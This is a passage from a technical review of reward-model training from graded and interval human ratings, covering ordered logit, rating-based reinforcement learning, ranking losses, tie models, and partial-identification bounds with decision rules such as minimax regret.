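The margin and scaled losses keep falling as the difference grows, so neither can capture that an answer was *only* slightly better. Afsharrad and colleagues object that these losses have no model of how people assign grades. This is slightly overstated for the margin loss, because $\sigma(d-m)$ is the probability that the difference plus a logistic error exceeds $m$. The loss is therefore a right-censored likelihood that treats "slightly better" as "better by at least $m$". The soft-label loss is lowest at $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.1 for a probability of 0.75, so it turns each grade into a single target difference that the developer has chosen in advance.

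### Results on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives the average over RewardBench's four categories and uses the symmetric version of ordered logit.

| Data | Base model | Ordered logit | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | **0.843** | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 |
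| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 0.779 | 0.749 | **0.800** | 0.694 |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.781 | **0.807** |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | **0.807** | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 0.749 | 0.727 | **0.756** | 0.699 |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | **0.764** | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 |

Ordered logit performs best in three of the six settings, and an older loss does in the rest. On average across all six, ordered logit leads the scaled loss by just under two percentage points. It does somewhat better on RM-Bench, a harder test, where it comes first in four settings. Wang and colleagues recommend RM-Bench over RewardBench, partly because some RewardBench pairs can be told apart by formatting. For example, correct and incorrect answers to its maths questions present their results in different styles.

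These comparisons rest on one training run per setting, and the paper's noise experiments suggest that results vary by several points. The researchers randomly moved a share of the HelpSteer2 grades up or down by one level. The RewardBench average was 0.808 when they changed 75% of the grades and 0.846 when they changed all of them. More noise should not improve the score, so a difference of about 0.04, such as the lead of 0.843 over 0.802, may be due to chance.

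The ranking of the older losses also differs between studies. In the HelpSteer2 experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model, the scaled loss beat plain Bradley–Terry training but the margin loss did not. Afsharrad and colleagues used the same data with the smaller Llama model and found that the margin loss did better than the scaled loss.

Ordered logit looks stronger when compared with plain Bradley–Terry training, which ignores the grades. On RewardBench, the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 433 to 282, and the average amount by which the worse answer outscored the better one in those pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in margin overstates the improvement, because the penalty on the cutpoints keeps all the rewards in a narrow band, while nothing constrains the Bradley–Terry rewards. Dividing each margin by the model's typical gap between answers would have made the comparison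 fairer. The error count doesn't depend on scale, but it is hard to reconcile with the main table. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so 282 errors give an error rate of 9.4%, whereas the table's average accuracy of 0.843 implies 15.7%. The average gives small and large categories equal weight, which may account for part of the difference.

The researchers also tested whether the model can predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, its predictions were off by 1.060 levels on average. For comparison, they froze models trained with the older losses, then fitted cutpoints to their reward differences. The best of these was off by 1.725 levels.

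That baseline is weak. Based on the distribution of grades that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer2, always guessing level 0 would give an average error of about 1.4, lower than that of any of the three frozen models. The researchers had fitted the cutpoints on the same pairs they used to train the models, and a model's reward differences are often larger on pairs it has already learned, so cutpoints fitted on fresh pairs might have done much better. Ordered logit still has about a quarter less error than the constant guess.

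The accuracy figures in the paper's text are for HelpSteer3 validation data, where about 55% of predicted grades were exactly right and 85% were within one level. The table for the HelpSteer2 test set gives lower figures, 29.7% and 72.5%. HelpSteer3 is more than four times as large, which may explain some of the difference. The HelpSteer2 model also overfitted, since it predicted 60.2% of its training grades exactly.

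The model uses one set of cutpoints for all annotators, but the HelpSteer3 data give some reason to doubt that one set is enough. Annotators from one company graded the general, science and coding tasks, and their grades cluster around "better". Annotators from another company graded the multilingual tasks, and their grades cluster around zero. The dataset's creators suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If the training differed, "slightly better" would cover a different range of reward differences for each company's annotators.

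### Ratings of single clips

Researchers in robot control have developed methods for learning from ratings of one item at a time. People watch short clips of a simulated robot and rate each as, for example, "bad", "neutral" or "good". The model assigns a reward to every step, and the sum of the rewards in a clip is the clip's return. For a chatbot's answer, the return would be the reward.

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets the boundaries between categories so that the model puts as many clips in each category as the person did, though not necessarily the same clips. Suppose a person has rated three clips "bad", two "neutral" and one "good". The method rescales the model's predicted returns to run from 0 to 1 and sorts them, giving, for example, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. It then places the first boundary between the third and fourth values, at 0.4,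 and the second between the fifth and sixth, at 0.9.

The probability of category $i$, with boundaries $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$, for a clip with rescaled return $R$ is

$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(R-b_i)(R-b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-b_j)(R-b_{j+1})}}.$$

The exponent is positive only when $R$ lies between the category's boundaries. Training minimises $-\log Q$ for the category the person chose. The constant $k$ expresses how consistent the ratings are. In the example, a return of 0.5 gives "neutral" a probability of 94% with $k = 30$, but only 37% with $k = 1$.

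In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) recommend a value near 1, although the best value varied by task. They also tried replacing the product in the exponent with $(R-c_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the category's midpoint. The two forms are identical when all categories are equally wide, because $(R-b_i)(R-b_{i+1})$ equals $(R-c_i)^2$ minus a quarter of the squared width. When widths differ, the original favours wide categories.

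The method was practical for people to use. Twenty participants each spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and they found rating less demanding. Robots trained on the ratings performed about as well as those trained on the comparisons, or better. But the participants used only two rating categories and the clips lasted one or two seconds, so the time saved may not carry over to long answers.

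Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, argue that this loss ignores the order of the categories. The criticism is only partly right, since $Q$ gives "good" a lower probability the further the return falls below the "good" range. They add a regression term that pulls each return towards a number computed from its rating. This improved results on six simulated tasks, but software generated all the ratings.

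### Ranking without boundaries

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, avoid boundaries altogether. Their method, R4, repeats these steps:

1. Draw one clip from each rating category.
2. Compute the predicted return of each clip and rank the clips, starting from 0.
3. Minimise the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings.

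If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67$. Exact ranks jump when two clips swap and provide no gradient, so R4 uses a smooth approximation of the ranks.

The paper proves which reward functions minimise this loss. It assumes that the rater sorts clips without error into categories covering separate ranges of return, that the model can represent the rater's true reward function, and that the ranks are exact. The minimisers are then precisely the functions that satisfy

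$$\text{rating}(i) < \text{rating}(j) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{return}(i) < \text{return}(j)$$

for every pair of clips in the data. The authors call this set complete, because it leaves out no function that agrees with the ratings, and minimal, because it contains no function that conflicts with them. It is the identified set for error-free categories with unknown cutpoints. Two clips in the same category can go in either order.

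The guarantee is useful but not specific to this loss, because counting the wrongly ordered pairs from different categories would have the same minimisers. The proof still holds if the ranks contain small errors, up to 0.41 of a rank with four categories.

According to a further analysis in the paper, the loss fits each clip's average rating when raters make mistakes. The learned order is then correct as long as better clips get higher ratings on average, though ordering clips by average rating may differ from ordering them by average latent score. The analysis doesn't account for the fact that training draws clips according to the mistaken ratings.

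Kharyal and colleagues criticise rating-based reinforcement learning for pulling all the clips in a category towards its midpoint, which can exclude the true reward function. The formula for $Q$ does this for middle categories. But because the $R^2$ terms cancel between the numerator and the denominator, the formula always pushes "good" clips towards 1 and "bad" clips towards 0. The objection still stands, because both effects impose distances that the rater never gave.

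In the experiments, software rated clips using a known reward function, and the researchers trained robots on the rewards each method learned. With a fixed set of ratings, R4 produced higher average returns than rating-based reinforcement learning on all three tasks. On Half Cheetah, the averages were 3,638 and 1,746. The paper reports that when ratings arrived during training, R4 reached significantly higher final returns than four other methods on four of six tasks and learned significantly faster on three.

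The statistics in the appendix are less favourable to R4. By the paper's own threshold, it learned faster than all four methods on only one task, Humanoid-stand. Some of the p-values for final returns also look too small for five runs per method. On Walker-walk, R4 averaged 737 and its closest rival 627, with standard deviations of 173 and 199. The paper gives a p-value of 0.005, but a t-test on these figures with five runs each gives about 0.4. The paper's test may have counted episodes from the same run as independent.

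A small study with people also supports the method. Eight participants rated clips from one or both of two tasks, and the researchers trained separate models on 100 ratings from each person. R4 beat rating-based reinforcement learning on both tasks, with average final returns of −28 against −45 on Reacher and 1,410 against 724 on Hopper. Participants chose their own number of categories, between 4 and 12, so "3" meant different things to different people. They could also skip any clip they felt unsure about, whereas a range would have let them record what they did know.

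### Turning ranges into comparisons

A developer can convert ranges into pairwise comparisons to use existing comparison software. If one answer's range lies entirely above the other's, that answer wins. If the ranges overlap, the pair is labeled a tie or left unlabeled. In the running example, A is rated [6, 9], B [5, 7] and C [1, 4], so A and B both beat C, and the pair of A and B is a tie or has no label.

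Leaving out undecided pairs is common. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a reward model for robots, excludes pairs with equal rewards to avoid forcing their scores to be equal. Both HelpSteer papers leave out pairs at level 0. Leaving the pair A and B unlabeled has the same effect as the projection loss inside the ranges, since in both cases the rest of the training process determines their order.

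Labelling the pair as a tie makes a stronger claim. A simple way to do it, which *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment from the Perspective of Reward Design* (2025) describes, is to average the losses for "A wins" and "B wins". Another is to give ties a probability of their own. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) presents a model by Rao and Kupper that shifts the Bradley–Terry probabilities by a constant $\alpha \ge 0$:

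$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(j \succ i) = \sigma(-d - \alpha),$$
$$P(\text{tie}) = \sigma(\alpha - d) - \sigma(-\alpha - d), \qquad d = r_i - r_j.$$

This is ordered logit with three levels and cutpoints at $\pm\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ rules out ties and gives Bradley–Terry. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) writes the constant as $\theta = e^{\alpha}$. *Reward Lightning* (2026) sets $\theta = 5$ in a reward model for video, so that two equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time. According to that paper, plain Bradley–Terry models often give tied videos very different scores, and the tie model gives them closer scores.

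Using a tie label to pull two items' scores together makes sense when the rater has judged the items equally good, but overlapping ranges don't express that judgement. A's latent score could be anywhere from 1 point below B's to 4 points above it, and labelling the pair a tie treats this uncertainty as evidence that the gap is close to zero. In the *Goldilocks* experiments, people could often tell apart items whose ranges overlapped.

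A developer could instead keep the range for the gap, [−1, 4], and use its known bounds in place of learned cutpoints in the likelihood for graded comparisons. Nobody appears to have tested this small extension of the published methods. The table compares the losses for A and B under each treatment, with $\theta = 5$ for the tie model and a logistic error with a scale of one point for the range.

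| Reward of A minus B | No label | Average of both wins | Tie model | Range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.02 | 2.52 | 0.71 |

Both tie losses are lowest when the rewards are equal. The loss in the last column is lowest when A leads by 1.5 points, the difference between the midpoints. This preferred lead again comes from the assumed error distribution.

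Converting ranges to comparisons also discards information about the decided pairs. The ranges limit A's lead over C to between 2 and 8 points, but "A beats C" sets no upper limit, and the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the lead grows. A margin loss with $m = 2$ would preserve the lower limit. Conversion also removes the overall level of the scores, so three poor answers and three excellent ones can produce identical comparisons. The advantage is that if a rater scores everything a point too high, the comparisons between answers scored by that rater don't change.

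Ties can also combine to imply an order that the ranges don't establish. Answer E has the range [8, 9], which overlaps A's range and lies above B's, so E ties with A and beats B. A also ties with B. The tie model fits these three comparisons best by placing A halfway between E and B, and so above B. But A's latent score could still be 6 and B's 7.

Two studies suggest that converted scores are a poor substitute for direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models did comparatively badly when trained on HelpSteer2 ratings that had been converted into preferences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 7,000 pairs of answers. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it compared the two answers directly, only 3.9% tied, and the paper's measure of how well the judge picks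 the better answer rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. For pairs like A and B, a developer may therefore learn more by showing both answers to the rater again than by choosing a more sophisticated loss.

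## When do ranges settle which output is better?

Interval likelihoods and partial-label losses both produce a ranking even when the raters' ranges allow either order. To see how much of that ranking comes from the ratings, a developer can work out every ranking that the ratings allow. Economists developed methods for this, called partial identification, for problems such as surveys that record an income bracket instead of an exact income. No published study appears to have applied them to ranges for chatbot answers, so the worked examples with rated answers are calculations, not experimental results.

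### Bounds on an average and on a difference

As in the interval likelihood, the reward $r(x)$ is the average of the raters' latent scores $s$ for answer $x$. If every range contains the latent score, then $l \le s \le u$ for each rater, and the averages obey the same inequalities:

$$E[l \mid x] \;\le\; r(x) \;\le\; E[u \mid x].$$

Manski and Tamer (2002), in *Inference on Regressions with Interval Data on a Regressor or Outcome*, derive bounds from interval data without assuming anything about where the values lie inside their intervals. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains that the bounds on an average are sharp, meaning every value between them is possible. The reward would equal $E[l \mid x]$ if every latent score were at the bottom of its range, and $E[u \mid x]$ if every score were at the top.

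These bounds hold even if raters' choice of range depends on the latent score, for example because they give wider ranges to answers they dislike. An interval likelihood doesn't allow for this dependence. But the bounds require ranges that contain the latent score, and raters' ranges sometimes don't.

A's lead over B is smallest when A is as low as possible and B is as high as possible, and largest in the opposite case:

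$$E[l_A] - E[u_B] \;\le\; r(A) - r(B) \;\le\; E[u_A] - E[l_B].$$

Molinari uses the same subtraction to bound the difference between the average outcomes of two treatments. If every rater gives A [6, 9], B [5, 7] and C [1, 4], A's average lead is between −1 and 4 over B and between 2 and 8 over C, the same limits as for a single rater. Without further assumptions, A is certain to be better on average than another answer only if A's average lower bound is above the other's average upper bound.

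Because the rule uses averages, it can settle which output is better even when some raters' ranges overlap. Suppose one rater gives A [6, 9] and B [5, 7], and another gives A [8, 9] and B [5, 6]. A's average lower bound is 7 and B's average upper bound is 6.5, so A is better on average by at least half a point. This is the average of A's smallest possible leads under the two raters' ranges, −1 and 2. If every rater's ranges for A and B overlap, none of these smallest leads is above zero, so averaging can't show that A is better.

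It also matters who rates which answer. In Molinari's treatment example, each person receives only one treatment, so we don't see the outcome of the other. Without further assumptions, the bounds on the difference in average outcomes always include zero. The same happens if each rater sees only one of two answers, because a missing rating on a 0–10 scale could be anything in [0, 10]. Suppose half the raters see A and give it exactly 10, while the other half see B and give it exactly 0. Over all raters, A's average could be as low as 5 and B's as high as 5, so even this result doesn't prove that A is better. A developer can avoid the problem by having every rater score both answers, or by assigning answers to raters at random so that each group is representative.

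### A partial order

The rule gives a partial order, which means it orders some pairs but not others. Adding answers D, with the range [3, 10], and E, with [8, 9], to the running example makes five answers, which form ten pairs. The ranges settle only four of these pairs. E is better than B and C, and A and B are both better than C.

Definite orderings are transitive. If one answer's lower bound is above a second's upper bound, and the second's lower bound is above a third's upper bound, the first must also be better than the third. Open pairs are not transitive: the ranges don't settle how A compares with either E or B, but E is certainly better than B. Sorting answers into tiers and treating everything within a tier as equally good would therefore be a mistake.

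Best-of-N sampling doesn't need a complete order, because it only returns the top answer. An answer can be the best only if its upper bound is at least as high as every other answer's lower bound. Here the highest lower bound is E's, at 8, so only A, D and E could be the best. The developer can discard B without knowing whether it is better than A. In *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, Manski (2019) describes the principle of avoiding options that another option is certain to beat as "close to universally accepted".

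Collecting more of the same ranges won't rank every pair of outputs. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, explains that solving an identification problem requires either stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. A direct comparison of A and B would be a different kind of data. So would a second range for each answer after the rater has checked its facts, if checking lets the rater narrow the range.

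### What a restricted class of models adds

A reward model can settle more pairs because it links the scores of different answers. Suppose the reward depends only on the number of worked examples in an answer, and each extra example changes it by the same amount:

$$r(x) = \alpha + \beta x.$$

Three answers have these ranges:

| Answer | Worked examples | Range |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | [1, 3] |
| G | 1 | [2, 4] |
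| H | 4 | [5, 7] |

The ranges for F and G overlap, so on their own they allow G's lead over F to be anywhere from −1 to 3 points. Adding H's range settles their order. F scores at most 3 and H at least 5, and H has four more worked examples than F, so the reward must rise by at least 2 points over four examples. The slope $\beta$ is therefore at least 0.5. It is at most 1.5, because the largest possible rise is from 1 to 7. G has one more example than F, so every line that fits the ranges puts G ahead by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

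Among the lines that fit, F's reward can be anything from 1 to 3 and G's anything from 2 to 4. These ranges overlap, but no single line gives F a higher reward than G. A developer who works out the two ranges separately would miss this, so the developer has to bound the difference between the rewards directly. *Quantile-Only Regression* (2026) similarly turns bounds on group averages into restrictions on the coefficients of a linear model.

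The line also ranks answers that nobody has rated. An answer with two worked examples would score between 3 and 5 and be better than G. An answer with 40 would be better than all of them, but that depends entirely on the line continuing that far.

Weaker restrictions can also help. Molinari discusses the assumption that a higher dose of a treatment never makes the outcome worse. A developer might similarly assume that correcting a factual error never makes an answer worse. Suppose B has the range [5, 7] and a corrected version of B has [4, 8]. Based on the ranges alone, the corrected version could be anywhere from 3 points worse than B to 3 points better. With the assumption, it is between 0 and 3 points better. The assumption determines the direction of the difference, and the ranges only limit its size. *Monotone Response for Random Objects* (2026) extends this kind of assumption to cases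 where the quantity of interest is itself an interval, which makes it more relevant to conjunctive ranges.

Lipschitz narrowing, which limits how quickly the reward can change between similar answers, is another restriction of this kind.

### Testing every model that fits

The same approach works for any class of models $\mathcal{F}$. The developer finds the smallest and largest possible lead of A over B:

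$$\Delta_{\min} = \min_{r \in \mathcal{F}}\,[r(A) - r(B)], \qquad \Delta_{\max} = \max_{r \in \mathcal{F}}\,[r(A) - r(B)],$$

considering only models whose rewards lie within the bounds for every rated answer. If $\Delta_{\min}$ is above zero, A is better under every model that fits. If $\Delta_{\max}$ is below zero, B is better. Otherwise the order is open.

A similar test exists in multiple criteria decision aiding, which develops methods for comparing options with several qualities. Corrente, Greco and Słowiński (2012), in *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations*, call one option "necessarily" preferred to another if it is at least as good under every value function that fits the person's stated preferences, and "possibly" preferred if it is at least as good under at least one of them. A definite ordering of A above B therefore means that B is not "possibly" preferred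 to A.

In that paper, the ranges apply to separate criteria instead of an overall score. For example, a rater might give these ranges for accuracy and clarity:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | [7, 8] | [4, 5] |
| B | [5, 6] | [5, 6] |

Suppose the overall score is a weighted average, with weight $w$ on accuracy. A's lead is smallest when A is at its worst on both criteria and B is at its best:

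$$w(7-6) + (1-w)(4-6) = 3w - 2.$$

A is certain to be better if accuracy's share of the weight, $w$, is more than two-thirds. So if the person's choices between other answers show that $w$ is at least 0.7, we know A is better without knowing the exact weight or scores.

When the reward is linear in its features, finding $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ means solving linear programmes, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) solves such programmes for each pair of options. A developer could do the same for a reward model that keeps its language model frozen and trains only the final linear layer.

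But that layer may have too many weights for the ranges to restrict it. Suppose it has 4,096 inputs and the developer has ranges for 1,000 answers. If the numerical representations of those answers are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the weights can be chosen to give the answers any 1,000 scores. The test then settles no comparisons between those answers beyond the ones the ranges already settle. An unrated answer could receive any reward unless its representation is a weighted sum of the rated ones. Limiting the size of the weights would rule out extreme rewards, but the limit would then partly determine which pairs have a definite order.

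For a full neural network, the problem is no longer a linear programme, and a search may miss the smallest or largest lead. The developer could train a copy of the model to make A's lead over B as small as possible, with a penalty for scores outside the ranges. If the copy ranks B above A and still fits every range, the ranges don't settle which output is better. If it doesn't, there may be no such model, or the search may have failed to find one.

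### When the model class is wrong

A test over the wrong class of models can give a definite but false answer. Suppose the latent scores of F, G and H are 3, 2 and 5. All three lie within their ranges, and F is better than G by one point. The linear model still fits the ranges, so there is no sign of an error, but it puts G ahead of F by at least half a point.

A model that fits can therefore still be wrong, but if no model in a class fits, the class must be wrong. Fankhauser and Peled (2026) make this distinction for regression models in *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates*: an empty identified set rejects the model, but a nonempty one shows only that the model is compatible with some possible values of the missing data.

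There is also a misleading case, in which the class barely fits. Suppose the developer adds answer I, which has two worked examples. The table shows how the slope changes as I's range moves up the scale.

| Range for I | Slopes that fit F, G, H and I |
|---|---|
| [4, 6] | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| [4.5, 6.5] | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| [5, 7] | exactly 1 |
| [6, 8] | none |

I's range is 2 points wide in every row, so the rater is equally certain in each. The slope becomes more precise only because fewer lines can pass through all four ranges. Molinari calls such results "spuriously tight", drawing on work by Ponomareva and Tamer on linear models with interval outcomes. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) also warns that researchers may mistake this precision for a sign that the data are informative.

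Using only some of the ranges can hide the conflict. In the last row, no line fits all four answers. A developer who used only F, G and H would find a slope between 0.5 and 1.5, while one who used only F, G and I would find a slope between 2 and 3. These results contradict each other, but neither developer would see a problem. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) proves that this can happen more generally when no model satisfies all the restrictions. A developer should therefore check that some model fits all the ranges before relying on results from only some of them.

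If no model fits, the developer can relax the restrictions. Widening all four ranges in the last row by half a point at each end is just enough for one line to fit, with a slope of 1. But the slope looks exact only because the developer stopped widening the ranges as soon as a line fitted. Widening them further would show how quickly the orderings become uncertain.

The developer can also treat the line as an approximation instead of the truth, an option Molinari attributes to Ponomareva and Tamer. The developer considers every combination of latent scores that the ranges allow and fits an ordinary least-squares line to each. For F, G and H, the slopes run from about 0.46 to 1.54. This approach always yields a line, even if the true relationship is curved. But a positive slope now describes only the general trend. For example, the scores 3, 2 and 5 give a positive slope of about 0.62, although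 G is worse than F.

A developer might prefer the linear model because it is simple. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) criticises how researchers often use Occam's razor to pick the simplest of several theories that fit the data. Manski knows of no serious basis for believing that simpler theories are more likely to be true. On this view, the linear model's simplicity may be a good reason to use it for speed, but it is not evidence that G is better than F.

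### Averaging or intersecting raters' ranges

When several people rate the same answer, the developer has to decide whether they share one latent score or each have their own. If each rater has their own, the bounds on the average reward are the averages of the raters' bounds. If they share one, the developer can intersect the ranges instead.

Suppose two raters both give A the range [6, 9], but one gives B [5, 7] and the other gives B [3, 5.5]. Averaging gives B the range [4, 6.25], which overlaps A's, so either could be better. Intersecting assumes that both raters' ranges contain the same shared score, and it gives B the range [5, 5.5]. This is entirely below A's range, so A is better if that assumption holds.

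Molinari describes intersection bounds for treatments, where researchers assume that a treatment's average outcome is the same for every value of some other variable. For ratings, that variable would be the rater's identity. If the intersection is empty, the assumption must be false, but a narrow intersection doesn't confirm it. If the second rater gave B [3, 5.05], the intersection would be only 0.05 points wide. It would look precise, but it would be narrow only because the raters nearly contradict each other.

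A weaker assumption is that raters agree on how much better A is than B, even if some score more harshly than others. The developer can then intersect the ranges for A's lead instead of those for the scores. Suppose the second rater scores everything two points lower and gives A [4, 7] and B [1, 3.5]. The table compares the resulting bounds on A's lead.

| Assumption | Raters use the same scale | Second rater is two points harsher |
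|---|---|---|
| Each rater has their own scores | −0.25 to 5 | −0.25 to 5 |
| Raters share the gap | 0.5 to 4 | 0.5 to 4 |
| Raters share both scores | 0.5 to 4 | no scores fit |

Assuming that all raters see the same difference in quality between two outputs is enough to settle which is better in both cases. This is still a strong assumption, because an expert and a beginner may disagree about how much a technical explanation improves an answer.

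One careless rating can also make the intersection exclude the right score or leave it empty. An average over many raters changes less, and the median changes even less. If every range contains its rater's latent score, the median score lies between the median lower and upper bounds. Suppose three raters give B [4, 5.5]. Two give A [6, 9], but the third misreads A and gives it [0, 1]. A's average lower bound is 4, which is below B's upper bound of 5.5, so the averages don't settle which output is better. A's median lower bound is 6, so A has the higher median score.

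The developer may instead want to know what share of raters would score A higher, which is closer to what pairwise training estimates. In the example with two raters, the second rater's ranges put A above B and the first rater's allow either order, so the share is either 50% or 100%.

### Sampling error in the bounds

The average bounds describe all the raters a developer could ask, but the developer has ratings from only a sample of them. If the same raters score both answers, the smallest possible lead of A over B is the average of $l_A - u_B$, and the developer can test it like any other average.

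Suppose $l_A - u_B$ averages 0.5 in the sample, with a standard deviation of 2. With 16 raters, the standard error is 0.5 and the one-sided 95% lower limit for the average is about −0.3, so the data don't show that A is better. With 64 raters and the same average and standard deviation, the limit rises to about 0.1, and the data do show that A is better. More ratings help here because the order was already identified and the sample was just too small. If the true average of $l_A - u_B$ were −0.25, a larger sample would only show more clearly that B could still be better.

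*Statistical Inference for Interval Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2009) gives an example with both kinds of uncertainty. A survey asked 3,860 people for the percentage chance that they would lose their job in the next year. The average answer was 14.8%, but 172 people didn't answer. The overall average would be 14.1% if they had all answered 0%, and 18.6% if they had all answered 100%. The missing answers create this range, and sampling error makes each end of it uncertain.

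A confidence interval can be designed to cover either the whole range of possible values or only the true value. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, show that a shorter interval is usually enough to cover the true value. If the range is wide, the true value can be close to only one end of it, so sampling error matters only at that end. A 95% interval can then extend 1.645 standard errors beyond each estimated bound, instead of the usual 1.96.

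This shortcut fails when the range is narrow compared with the sampling error, because the true value can then be close to both ends. The interval's actual coverage can fall to about 90%. Imbens and Manski correct this by choosing the number of standard errors $C$ so that

$$\Phi\!\left(C + \frac{\text{estimated width}}{\text{standard error}}\right) - \Phi(-C) = 0.95,$$

where the standard error is the larger of those for the two bounds. $C$ is 1.96 if the width is zero and about 1.68 if the width equals one standard error, and it approaches 1.645 as the range gets wider.

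Whether a confidence interval should cover a single true value or a whole range of true values depends on what raters mean by a range. Stoye argues that covering the true value makes sense if one exists, even if the data can't reveal it exactly. That fits disjunctive ranges. Molinari points out that some survey respondents hold imprecise beliefs, so the truth is an interval and the confidence interval should cover all of it. The same argument applies to conjunctive ranges.

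Fankhauser and Peled show that replacing ranges with midpoints can make the direction of an effect look more certain. They studied whether impatience, measured by people's discount rates, predicts on-time graduation from high school. An experiment had recorded each person's rate only as a range. When they used midpoints, higher discount rates went with a lower chance of graduating on time, with an estimated effect of −0.086 (95% confidence interval −0.152 to −0.020). When they allowed every rate within the ranges, the confidence set ran from −0.226 to 0.020, which includes zero.

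The result is wider partly because of the ranges and partly because the two intervals come from different statistical procedures. When both use the same procedure, the set that allows for the ranges is only about 27% wider than the one based on midpoints. By that figure, the change of procedure accounts for slightly more than half of the total increase in width.

The example also shows the value of sharp bounds. An earlier method, which checks the model's restrictions one at a time instead of together, gave a set from −0.396 to 0.403 on the same data. For a reward model, the set of possible leads may likewise be wide because the method doesn't use all the information in the ratings, rather than because the ratings contain too little.

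### Choosing between outputs that remain unsettled

A developer who has to return an answer needs a rule for pairs where the ranges don't settle which output is better. Manski (2019) notes that there is no clearly best way to choose between two options when neither is certain to be at least as good as the other. Two well-known rules are minimax regret and maximin.

Regret is the number of points lost by choosing the worse answer. If the ranges of A and B overlap, choosing A can lose at most $u_B - l_A$, and choosing B can lose at most $u_A - l_B$. Minimax regret picks the answer with the smaller maximum loss, so it picks A when

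$$u_B - l_A < u_A - l_B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{l_A + u_A}{2} > \frac{l_B + u_B}{2}.$$

The rule picks the answer with the higher midpoint. If a model class links the two scores, the developer should instead use the range of A's possible leads over B, from $\Delta_{\min}$ to $\Delta_{\max}$. Choosing A can then lose at most $-\Delta_{\min}$ and choosing B at most $\Delta_{\max}$, so the rule picks A if $\Delta_{\min} + \Delta_{\max}$ is above zero.

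Maximin picks the answer with the higher lower bound, which is the worst score it could have. Maximin and minimax regret both prefer A, with the range [6, 9], to B, with [5, 7], but they disagree about B and D, whose range is [3, 10]. Maximin picks B, because B scores at least 5 and D might score only 3. Minimax regret picks D, which has the higher midpoint (6.5 against 6), because choosing D can lose at most 4 points relative to B, while choosing B can lose up to 5 relative to D.

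*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) calls maximin "ultra-pessimistic" and shows that it typically ignores the data and keeps the status quo. Suppose a chatbot's default answer has a known score of 5 and a new answer has the range [4.9, 10]. Maximin keeps the default to avoid a possible loss of 0.1 points, even though the new answer might be 5 points better. That caution is easier to defend if a low score means serious harm, such as a dangerous dose in a medical answer.

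Choosing at random can reduce the maximum regret further, as Manski's 2022 paper explains. Suppose a developer shows A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. If B is better, it is by at most 1 point, so the expected loss is at most $p$. If A is better, it is by at most 4 points, so the expected loss is at most $4(1-p)$. Setting $p = 0.8$ makes both limits 0.8 points, whereas always choosing A could lose 1 point. For D and B, showing D with probability 5/9 reduces the maximum expected loss from 4 points to about 2.2. These losses are averages over many users, and any one user could still get the worse answer.

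Sampling error changes this calculation. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, give an exact rule for an estimate $\hat m$ of the midpoint of the possible leads. The estimate has normal errors with standard error $\sigma$, and the true lead is within a known distance $k$ of the true midpoint. If $k$ is no more than $\sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about $1.25\sigma$, the rule picks A whenever $\hat m$ is positive. If $k$ is larger, one optimal rule picks A with probability

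$$\frac{\hat m + k^*}{2k^*} \quad \text{for } -k^* \le \hat m \le k^*, \qquad \text{where } \frac{k^*}{2k} - \frac12 + \Phi\!\left(-\frac{k^*}{\sigma}\right) = 0 \text{ and } k^*>0.$$

Beyond $k^*$ in either direction, it chooses without randomising. For A and B, the possible leads run from −1 to 4, so $k$ is 2.5. With an estimated midpoint of 1.5, the rule gives:

| Standard error $\sigma$ | Probability of choosing A |
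|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 86% |
| 2 | 100% |

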